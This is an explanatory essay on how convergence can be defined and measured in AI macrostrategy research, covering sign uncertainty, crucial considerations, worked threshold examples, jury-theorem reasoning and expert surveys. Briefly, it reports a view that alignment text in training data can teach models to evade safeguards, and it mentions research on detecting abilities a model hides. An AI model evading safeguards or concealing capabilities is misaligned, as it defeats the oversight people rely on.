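# What counts as convergence in AI macrostrategy

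## AI macrostrategy and why its convergence is disputed

AI macrostrategy is research on which large-scale goals and priorities would make the outcome of advanced AI better, and why. Researchers might ask whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, what a good future would contain, or whether avoiding disasters deserves as much of the effort as it now gets. The field has no settled name. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that much of the same work used to be called "global priorities research" and that many groups doing it never use the word "macrostrategy". *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes "AI strategy", a near-synonym, as research that informs interventions to "make AI go better". "Macrostrategy" on its own is an older and wider term for the study of how present actions may shape humanity's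 long-term future, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed.

80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research on AI, and gives Forethought, a small research group that studies very rapid AI progress, as the clearest example. Others work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and at grantmaking organisations.

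Some AI macrostrategy researchers make forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and its updated model from December 2025. Others make arguments. Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, for example, argues for preparing now for many neglected problems besides AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Other researchers list goals and rate them, and some advise funders and governments. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation.

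AI macrostrategists seldom find out whether they were right, because the AI systems and political situations they theorise about mostly do not exist yet, as 80,000 Hours points out. In a laboratory science, agreement usually follows a result that others can reproduce. Macrostrategists can agree without such a result, or disagree for years without anyone having made an obvious mistake. This is a large part of why both insiders and outsiders dispute whether the field is making progress.

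### Intermediate goals and sign uncertainty

Much of the dispute concerns intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single project. Tighter regulation of AI developers is one example. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, uses nearly the same definition. Funders need goals at this level because "reduce AI risk" is too broad to fund directly, and they cannot judge a project without some view of whether its goal is worth reaching.

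Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, described the difficulty in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He was concerned with transformative AI, which he defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe from such software, or it might raise the risk by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might help, if economic growth makes politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. In both cases, people are unsure whether they can reach the goal and also whether reaching it would do good or harm. The second doubt is called sign uncertainty.

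Muehlhauser worked out in a footnote what sign uncertainty costs. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

(0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now move 20 of the 60 percentage points from "nothing" to "a harm of 100 units". The expected value becomes

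(0.4 × 100) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The chance of a large benefit has not changed, and benefit is still twice as likely as harm, yet the grant has lost half its value. Each further point that moves from "nothing" to "harm" takes away one more unit, so the grant is worth nothing once harm is as likely as benefit.

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that many grants would fail so long as a few succeeded greatly. Such a funder can tolerate many grants that do nothing but far fewer that do damage. Because it also requires a minimum return per dollar, it may drop a goal that it still expects to do some good. Muehlhauser added that he had met sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the organisation's other areas, such as technical work on making AI systems do what their designers want.

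The same numbers give a rough estimate of what strategy research could be worth. If a study could show beforehand that a grant would do harm, the funder would decline it, and the expected value would rise from 20 units back to 40. The study would then be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself. This holds only if researchers can find out in time what determines whether the grant helps or harms, which is in doubt for many questions about AI. Open Philanthropy funded research into which intermediate goals were good, but in 2020 it had no concrete list of goals it favoured because its expectations about their effects were still changing as its staff learned more.

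### Crucial considerations

A single argument can make a goal that seemed beneficial seem harmful, or the reverse. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* said its subject was the search for such arguments, which it called crucial considerations. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a July 2014 talk at Oxford, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. He compared it to a hiker's discovery, after fine-tuning her route and the amount of water she carries, that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes the fine-tuning useless. For people who judge actions by their total consequences, he defined it more precisely as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of achieving some high-level subgoal.

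Several of these can bear on the same question, each pointing the opposite way from the last. Bostrom called such a series a deliberation ladder and illustrated it with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Funding it looks good because it promises better medicine and cleaner energy, then bad because terrorists or armies could use it. But someone will probably develop it anyway, so responsible people should get there first. If they are already ahead, however, more funding only shortens the time to prepare. Yet serious preparation may start only when a large project does, which is a reason to start early. The ladder continues, and Bostrom saw no reason to think he had reached the top. He still advised avoiding irrevocable steps and funding more analysis in the meantime, so a ladder need not rule out stable recommendations.

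He also suggested asking whether the world should want more or less of various broad quantities before asking how anyone might change them. He guessed that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, because fast hardware would bring powerful AI sooner and let people with less understanding build it. Someone who expected another technology to wipe out humanity first would guess the opposite. He found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad. By this reasoning, even a departmental secretary who sets up a mailing list for computer scientists might make the world slightly worse by speeding up AI research.

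Bostrom's "crucial consideration" and Muehlhauser's "sign uncertainty" describe the same problem at different stages. A crucial consideration is an argument someone has found. Sign uncertainty remains when people suspect there are more such arguments but cannot say which conclusion they will support.

### Muehlhauser's account of 2021

Strategic clarity means knowing enough about which intermediate goals are good to commit large resources to them. In 2021 Muehlhauser, writing for himself rather than his employer, called the lack of it one of the main obstacles to spending money well on AI governance. He was writing about the part of the field that gives great weight to the long-term future. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people there, and reported "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They disagreed on whether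 faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and on the most likely routes to catastrophe. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before, perhaps because more people had become experienced, bringing more views. He felt that strategists working on pandemics had found it easier to reach consensus or clarity.

According to a footnote, Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it could feel clear enough to spend heavily on a goal. Muehlhauser thought that consensus and clarity probably go together, though, and that in this case the lack of agreement reflected questions that were hard to resolve on the evidence. A funder may have good reasons for a goal that most experts reject, and experts may all favour a goal for bad reasons, so the number of people who agree is only some evidence of clarity.

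The account relies on one well-placed person's memory of private conversations. It includes no count of who held which view, and nobody else can check it.

One reader disputed part of it in the comments. Muehlhauser had cautioned that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals were good and had found it very hard. The reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, replied that almost no one had tried. The reader argued that a serious attempt would have left public traces, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, and had seen very little of that. Staff at several research centres had told the reader that nobody was working out which policies to pursue. The task also did not look so hard to the reader. Making sure that the people in charge are well equipped to decide in a crisis, for example, seemed clearly good, and the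 reader would have been surprised to find people in the field who disagreed.

Muehlhauser conceded that little such work was under way at any one time, but said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He said that even the reader's own goal lacked consensus, in some cases because critics thought it would make little difference, not because they thought it harmful. He and the reader agreed that the field lacked strategic clarity. They disagreed about how much agreement already existed on goals like the reader's, and about whether clarity was missing because the work was hard or because hardly anyone had tried it. The private work does not settle that second question, because analysis that never faces open criticism may fail to persuade people for reasons that have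 little to do with how hard the question is.

### What has changed since

These statements date from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the change to the growing number of donors it works with. Muehlhauser's 2020 post now carries a note on the organisation's website that some of the content may be out of date.

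Still looking for clarity, the organisation commissioned a survey, which Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. It asked 229 people with knowledge of the field about topics including 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 responded. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, in which he recalled his earlier doubts and wrote that "Much has changed since then". He now tentatively favoured twelve policy goals, including export controls on the most capable models, a licence requirement for developing them, and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Less than three years earlier, he had given tighter regulation as an example of a goal that might prove good or bad. He warned that any of the twelve might still do more harm than good, and that many experts opposed each of them.

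By July 2026 Muehlhauser was handing over the American part of this work. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, the co-founder of a think tank, would lead US AI policy, and Muehlhauser's team now concentrates on governance and international policy. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney finds it surprisingly hard to know which technical limits on AI would be worth enforcing today. As an example, he writes that the consensus in AI safety two or three years earlier favoured including alignment research in training text, so that models would understand what people want. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same text can teach models to evade safeguards.

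Watney's answer is to build institutions that can adapt as facts change, and to prefer measures that would help in many futures. He sees "essentially no downside" to a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI progress. This comes close to the goal that the reader had put to Muehlhauser five years earlier. A funder can adopt a goal without any critic changing their mind, so the resemblance is not evidence that the doubters of 2021 have done so.

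Other sources claim outright convergence. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) reports that majorities of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society supported 49 of 50 safety practices for AI developers. This does not contradict Muehlhauser, because an expert may want every company to let outsiders audit its models and still have no idea whether AI progress should be faster or slower. On dates, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the range of forecasts for human-level AI has narrowed and moved earlier, but it warns decision-makers against waiting for consensus, because disagreement may last until events settle the underlying questions.

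### Four meanings of convergence

Convergence, in its broadest sense, is any lasting reduction in the spread of a field's beliefs, recommendations or open questions. People who say that AI macrostrategy has or has not converged may mean any of four things. The first is consensus, where researchers give the same answer to a stated question. The second is stable recommendations, where advice holds up as new arguments and evidence arrive, even if people accept it for different reasons. The third is fewer and better-posed disagreements, where those who remain divided can say which question divides them and what would count as an answer. The fourth is a change of vocabulary or framing, where researchers adopt new terms or a new way of dividing up the subject, whether or not anyone's beliefs have changed.

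## How the four meanings come apart: an example with numbers

The numerical example below shows how a field can converge in one of these four meanings and not in another. All the figures are invented, and the gains and costs are in arbitrary units.

A group of AI macrostrategists is considering one action against one risk, say a new safety requirement for AI developers. If the risk is real, acting leaves the world 9 units better off than doing nothing. If it is not, acting leaves the world 1 unit worse off. A researcher who thinks the risk is real with probability p expects the action to be worth

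9p − 1(1 − p) = 10p − 1 units,

which is positive when p is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. She should therefore act even if she thinks the risk is probably not real, provided she gives it more than one chance in ten. For any gain B and cost H, the same steps give the rule

act when p > H/(B + H).

Only the ratio of gain to cost matters. If both were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 10%.

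Medical researchers proposed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form p > 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the good that treatment does a patient who has the disease and H is the harm it does a patient who does not. The paper notes that doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds tend to differ from the ones they follow in practice. Doctors still weigh benefit against harm by intuition. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* explains, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Similar reasoning appears in work on AI. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the bar for taking warnings of an AI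 catastrophe seriously should be low. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two rival states, each state switches from racing to pausing once the harm from losing control of AI passes a threshold.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe a way to misuse the rule. If doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment prevents, they count that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the gain. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by giving a low probability of catastrophe because she expects governments to act, and then using that low figure to argue that governments need not act. In the example, p is therefore always the probability if nobody takes the action.

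### (a) Five researchers agree on the action but not on the risk

Five researchers put the probability that the risk is real at 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. All are above the 10% threshold, so all five act. They expect the action to be worth 0.5, 2, 4, 6 and 8 units respectively. If surveyed, they would agree unanimously on whether to act, but their estimates of how likely the risk is would span 75 percentage points.

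*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) found something similar in a survey of 111 AI experts. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

The five would still disagree about other decisions. Suppose someone offered them a study that would reveal, before they acted, whether the risk was real. The study would help them only by saving the cost of 1 if the risk was not real, so the researcher at 15% would pay up to 0.85 units for it, and the one at 90% would pay at most 0.1.

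Their agreement is fairly secure, because it survives any evidence that leaves everyone above 10%. Agreement on an action can be much more fragile when people also want different things. Suppose two researchers are considering another policy. The first thinks the risk is 80% likely to be real, and values the policy at +1 if it is and −1 if it is not. The second thinks the risk is 20% likely to be real, and values the policy at −1 if it is and +1 if it is not. Both expect the policy to be worth 0.6 units, so both support it. If new evidence brings them both to 60%, the policy is worth +0.2 to the first and −0.2 to the second, so they now agree on the probability but disagree about the policy.

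The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagined a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. He argued that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge should give their unanimity no weight, because their reasons conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces several impossibility results about combining people's preferences to the same problem, in which disagreements cancel out.

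The five researchers' agreement is also spurious by Mongin's definition, because they assign different probabilities. But they want the same outcomes, and all of their probabilities give them a reason to act. They disagree only about how strong that reason is.

### (b) Four researchers nearly agree on the risk but not on the action

Now suppose the option has a larger downside, with a gain of 1 if the risk is real and a loss of 1 if it is not. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Four researchers put the probability at 46, 48, 52 and 54%. Their estimates are within 8 points of each other, but two advise against the option and two advise in favour.

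None of the four researchers thinks the choice matters much on average. The one at 46% expects the option to lose 0.08 units, the one at 54% expects it to gain 0.08, and the other two expect changes half that size. A funder who asked all four for a yes or no would still get a tie and might mistake it for a deep disagreement.

They could agree to find out more. A study that settled whether the risk was real would be worth at least 0.46 units to each of them, far more than the option itself. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) allows for this in medicine by giving doctors two thresholds instead of one. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test first in between.

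Without a study, the option will go ahead if any one of the four can take it alone, even though half of them oppose it, but not if each has a veto. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models how often the first situation leads to mistakes. In the model, everyone wants the common good, and their estimates of an initiative's value differ only by random error. If the initiative is harmful by the typical size of an error (one standard deviation), the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about 50%, and that chance rises as more people join. The paper's remedy is for each person to act only when their estimate is more than barely positive. If true values are spread around zero as widely as the errors, four people do best when each waits for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

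### (c) A new consideration reverses two of the five

The five researchers at 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90% all favoured the safety requirement when its cost was 1. Someone then points out that it would push some AI development into countries with weaker rules, and they all accept that this raises the cost to 4. The threshold becomes 4/(9 + 4), or about 31%. The researchers at 15% and 30% now oppose the requirement and the other three still support it, although none of them has changed their estimate of how likely the risk is to be real.

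The researcher at 30% only just reverses, since she now expects the requirement to lose 0.1 units. Setting the expected value to zero gives the largest harm each researcher would accept, 9p/(1 − p). It is about 1.6 units for the researcher at 15%, 3.9 at 30%, 9 at 50%, 21 at 70% and 81 at 90%. The same argument is a crucial consideration for the first two and a detail for the other three. It would take a much worse side effect to change the most worried researcher's mind.

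Researchers can also reverse their advice without learning any new fact. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that a threshold depends on the decision-maker's values, so researchers who began to mind the original side effect four times as much would reverse in the same way. Watney described the advice on alignment research in training text as having turned around within two or three years, but that reversal looks more like the result of discovering a new side effect.

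### (d) New evidence reverses the action but not the rule

If the cost returns to 1 and strong evidence brings all five researchers down to 5%, each expects the requirement to lose 0.5 units, so all five oppose it. The rule "act if the probability is above 10%" is as good as before. It is a conditional recommendation, meaning a rule for what to do in which circumstances, and the circumstances have changed.

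Advice looks more stable when the adviser writes more of the reasoning into it. "Adopt the requirement" fails if either the cost rises to 4 or the probability falls to 5%. "Adopt it if the probability is above 10%" still holds if the probability falls, but not if the cost rises. "Adopt it if the probability is above H/(B + H)" holds in both cases, but a funder can't act on it without values for the probability, B and H.

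The five have also reached complete consensus on the probability. That consensus may not last if they reached it separately, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Two people each draw a ball in private from an urn, look at it and put it back. Both know that 5% of the balls are white. Someone then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. A person who drew a white ball reasons that the total is even only if the other person drew one too, and answers 5%. If both drew white balls, both answer 5%, but the total is certainly even. Anyone who hears both answers can work this out, including the two people themselves. So when researchers hold different private evidence, their agreement on a figure does not mean that their combined evidence supports it.

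### (e) The gap stays the same but has one cause instead of two

Two other researchers, X and Y, estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Both split it into the probability that human-level AI arrives this century and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. X gives 90% and 80%, which multiply to 72%. Y gives 30% and 30%, which multiply to 9%.

Over the next few years, Y sees faster progress than he expected and raises his first figure to 0.9. He also becomes more confident in safety research and lowers his second figure to 0.1. His answer is still 9%, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the gap between X and Y is still 63 points. If a 10% threshold applies, X still wants to act and Y does not.

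Their disagreement has nevertheless become easier to work on. At the start, accepting X's first figure would have moved Y only to 27%, and accepting X's second figure instead would have moved him only to 24%. Now they agree on the arrival of human-level AI, and the probability of catastrophe after it arrives is the crux, the question whose answer would change their view on the larger one. If they settled it, they would agree on the larger question too. But someone who looked only at that probability would conclude that X and Y had moved apart, because their gap on it has grown from 50 points to 70.

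A real debate shows a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics gave close to the same chance of powerful AI by 2100 (88% and 90%) but very different chances of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by then (20% and 0.12%).

### (f) A new question makes the gap look smaller

Finally, suppose X and Y estimate the probability of "serious harm" from AI this century instead of "catastrophe". X says 75% and Y says 60%. The gap has shrunk from 63 points to 15, but their answers to the original question would still be 72% and 9%.

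The new answers also reveal a new disagreement. Every catastrophe is also a serious harm, so the difference between each researcher's two answers is the probability of serious harm short of catastrophe. This is 3% for X and 51% for Y. Y thinks this outcome is slightly more likely than not, while X thinks that if AI does cause serious harm, the result will probably be a catastrophe.

Whether the new question is an improvement depends on the decision. The safety requirement's gain of 9 came from preventing a catastrophe, so Y cannot use his 60% in that calculation to conclude that he should support it. If a different measure would gain 1 unit by limiting any serious harm and lose 1 unit otherwise, the threshold would be 50%, and both would support it.

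The same Forecasting Research Institute project found much closer forecasts, 40% and 30%, when it asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, though this changed the substance of the question as well as its wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that wording alone can also shift answers in expert surveys. To measure such effects, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked half its respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year and the other half for the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability.

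The table shows which meaning of convergence each case would satisfy. Cases (a) and (b) describe a single moment, so for them the table gives the state of agreement at that moment.

| Case | Consensus | Stable recommendations | Fewer or better-posed disagreements | New vocabulary or framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Beliefs from 15% to 90%, threshold 10% | On the action, not on the probability | Yes, while everyone stays above 10% | No | No |
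| (b) Beliefs from 46% to 54%, threshold 50% | Nearly on the probability, not on the action | No | No | No |
| (c) Cost rises from 1 to 4 | Lost on the action, unchanged on the probability | No, two of five reverse | No | No |
| (d) Everyone moves to 5% | Yes, on both | The rule holds, the action reverses | Yes, the dispute over the probability ends | No |
| (e) Y's figures change, his total does not | On one factor, not on the total | No change | Yes, one disputed factor instead of two | No |
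| (f) "Catastrophe" becomes "serious harm" | Closer on the new question only | No change | No | Yes |

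## Convergence as agreement among researchers

Agreement is the most obvious measure of convergence, but researchers can agree and still be wrong. In the worked example, all five researchers reached consensus when they moved to 5%, but nobody ever found out whether the risk was real.

There are good reasons to define convergence as agreement among researchers. A minister or funder who cannot judge the arguments about AI can still ask how many researchers agree. Researchers can build on what they all accept without arguing for it again in every paper. And when competent people disagree for decades, probably none of them has found an argument good enough to end the dispute.

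### Chalmers's measure of progress

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) measured a field's progress by its "collective convergence to the truth", using mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology as the benchmark. He took the idea from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who wrote that physicists disagree at the frontier of research but share a "large body of settled, usable, uncontroversial theory". Van Inwagen thought that in philosophy the frontier is nearly the whole subject.

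Chalmers defines collective convergence as the rise in agreement, over a chosen period, on whichever answer is dominant at the end. To measure it, researchers list the questions that members of the field regarded as the big ones at the start of the period, then compare how far people agreed on the answers at the start and at the end. Convergence counts as large if it matches what the hard sciences achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

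The list of big questions has to come from the start of the period. Today's big questions are big partly because people disagree about them, so a list of what AI macrostrategists argue about now would miss any question they have settled since then. A list for 2021 would include whether AI progress should be faster or slower, which Muehlhauser named that year as a point of dispute.

Chalmers added truth to the measure because a field that came to agree on a mistake would otherwise count as making progress. For example, philosophers seem to have moved a long way towards atheism over the last two centuries, and he notes that theists will regard this as regress. Agreement alone is also much easier to reach than agreement on the truth. People can come to agree without learning anything if they copy one another, if the dissenters leave, or if someone words the question so loosely that nobody objects.

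Nobody can check the answers to most philosophical questions, so Chalmers compares philosophy with science. As long as scientists who agree are at least as likely to be right as philosophers who agree, less agreement in philosophy means less convergence to the truth. He can therefore argue that philosophy has made less progress without deciding which philosophers are right. Although low agreement can show that a field has not converged on the truth, high agreement cannot show that it has, so agreement among researchers cannot establish that AI macrostrategy has converged in Chalmers's sense.

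Chalmers's evidence for low agreement came mainly from a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. Only one answer across its 30 questions, that there is an external world we can know about, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the leading answer had less than 60%. As a comparison from the sciences, he used the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set in 1900. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven, whereas none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement. Chalmers admitted that a single survey cannot show whether agreement has risen, and he would have wanted the same survey from 1809 and 1909 to measure that.

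### When agreement is evidence of truth

Because AI macrostrategists can seldom check their answers, it matters how much evidence their agreement gives an outsider. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, approaches this question using Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). According to the theorem, if the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a better than even chance of being right, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

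Take five judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.6⁵ + 5(0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 10(0.6³ × 0.4²) = 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.683.

If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 51 such judges it is right about 93% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows, from 32% with five judges to about 7% with 51.

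The size of the majority matters too. If judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes being correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. The result therefore depends only on the starting odds and the margin. Starting from even odds, a vote of 26 to 25 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as a single yes vote, and a vote of 30 to 21 gives 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1. So even a modest majority can be strong evidence, provided the judges are competent and independent.

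In Smith's example, voters are not independent if 99 out of 100 believe something only because the hundredth does, and their unanimous view is then no more likely to be right than one person's. Judges can discuss a question and remain independent. Jeremy Waldron, whom Smith cites, argued that they stop being independent only if one chooses an option just because another did, and David Estlund showed that following opinion leaders to some degree has the same effect as shrinking the group. Suppose the 51 judges belong to three schools of 17, and everyone in a school votes with its leader. There are then effectively three judges, and the majority is right 65% of the time instead of 93%. In a field with perhaps a few dozen dedicated researchers, agreement is much weaker evidence if they simply defer to a few well-known people than if they find one another's arguments convincing.

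Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough but doubts their competence. Her reason is myside bias, people's tendency to look for and judge evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favoured their own view more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. Philosophers will therefore tend to keep the answer they started with, whether or not it is right. Whether the group is competent depends on how many of its members started out right, and nobody can know that without already knowing the answer. Smith concludes that, on many questions, agreement among philosophers does not give even a provisional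 reason to believe what they agree on.

That conclusion seems too strong. Her argument shows that we lack good reason to think a group is competent, but someone may still think it more likely to be competent than not. Suppose they give a 70% chance that 51 judges are each right 60% of the time, and a 30% chance that a shared bias lowers this to 40%. The chance that the majority is right is then

(0.7 × 0.93) + (0.3 × 0.07) = 0.67.

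This is better than the 54% they would expect from a single judge, so the agreement is some evidence. But adding judges could not raise it above 70%, because they would all have the same bias. Smith could reply that nobody has any basis for the 70%. If so, that figure is the crux, and it probably differs between questions.

Smith expects the bias to be worst on concrete, practical questions with wide implications, such as the proper role of government, because people have strong opinions about these before they study them. Questions about the rules of modal logic are less prone to it, though philosophers can become attached to abstract views early too. G. A. Cohen observed that most of his generation at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those educated at Harvard mostly did not. Smith limits her argument to philosophy, and thinks that other disciplines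 do more to counteract the bias. But by her criteria, the central questions of AI macrostrategy look vulnerable to it. For example, the question of whether AI progress should be slower is concrete and has wide implications, and people come to it with opinions about technology and government.

### What AI experts agree on

The highest agreement comes from the survey of safety practices reported in full in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). In April and May 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied (55.4%). Most respondents agreed with each practice but one. On average, 85.2% agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. The most disputed practice was "avoid capabilities jumps", which would stop companies from deploying models much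 more capable than any existing ones, but only 16.2% disagreed with it.

Much of this agreement may be due to broad wording. One statement is that companies should put "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, which almost anyone could probably accept because it doesn't specify which restrictions are appropriate. Another is that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". An expert who thinks today's models already have such capabilities and one who thinks no model will for decades could both strongly agree, and then give opposite advice about the next model.

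Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because people who write standards can start from statements with broad support and fill in the details. That is reasonable for writing standards, but it makes the result weaker evidence of consensus on strategy, because experts are most likely to disagree about the details. Broad wording can also lower agreement. Schuett and colleagues think that staged release and similar practices got less support because the right way to release a model depends on circumstances that the statements left out.

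Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so some of the agreement could be spurious in Mongin's sense. Some may favour outside audits because they expect dangerous models, and others because they expect audits to reassure the public that models are safe. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including Muehlhauser, who two years earlier had reported very little consensus on goals. This doesn't mean he changed his mind, since the survey asked a different question.

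Rethink Priorities asked about goals directly in its 2022 survey for Open Philanthropy, in which 107 respondents rated how they would feel about funding for each goal. According to Rethink Priorities, respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could get lasting good outcomes from transformative AI, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and the date when transformative AI would arrive. Because the same people answered all these questions, a researcher could check whether those who support a goal also agree about the risk, or agree only on the action, as in case (a).

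This survey is the best suited to show whether there was consensus on intermediate goals, but it has done little to settle the question publicly. Rethink Priorities first gave the summary of results only to people who requested it, and later opened it to anyone with the link. The organization still expects readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents, and its public announcement gives no figures for support for any goal. Funders and researchers who have read the summary may know how much agreement there was, but outsiders have to rely on their accounts.

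*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. They rated how far solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 replied, and each rated only areas they knew.

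Each ranking therefore rests on only a few people's ratings. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, got the maximum importance rating of 5, but only three people rated it. If a fourth had given it a 2, its average importance rating would have fallen to 4.25 and its score from 21.25 to 18.06, moving it from first place to joint eighth. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results are only directional, yet their advice to funders cites "strong expert consensus" for work on dangerous-capability evaluations and related tools.

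The figures on disagreement are more useful where more people answered. Sixteen experts rated whether money would bring progress in detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, and their ratings had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.4 points. Twelve experts rated the same for building AI systems whose safety can be verified, and the standard deviation was about 1.7 points on a scale only four points wide. Experts agreed most about evaluating and monitoring models and disagreed most about how to build safety in. This is close to Muehlhauser's complaint about strategy, although these questions are much narrower than his.

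### Forecasts in 2026

Numerical forecasts make people's views easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and members of the public. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that human-level AI exists. The institute defined human-level AI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If the panel does reach that agreement, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

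The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 measures uncertainty rather than disagreement. If every expert gave exactly this range, they would agree completely and still be very unsure of the date. The two groups' medians are only three years apart, but medians don't show how much members of the same group disagree.

The question also makes agreement the test of truth, since human-level AI counts as existing once most panelists say it does. This spares the Forecasting Research Institute from judging the matter itself, but if the panel agreed by mistake, forecasts that matched its mistake would still count as correct. Asking people to predict a group's opinion can also confuse the results. Someone may think rapid progress is 20% likely but expect only 5% of panelists to say that it happened. After readers pointed out an error involving a question of this kind, the institute corrected its launch report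 and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

One of the panel's questions comes close to the repeated survey that Chalmers wanted. The institute asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought the electricity level most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common answer moved from the credit-card level to the electricity level. The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

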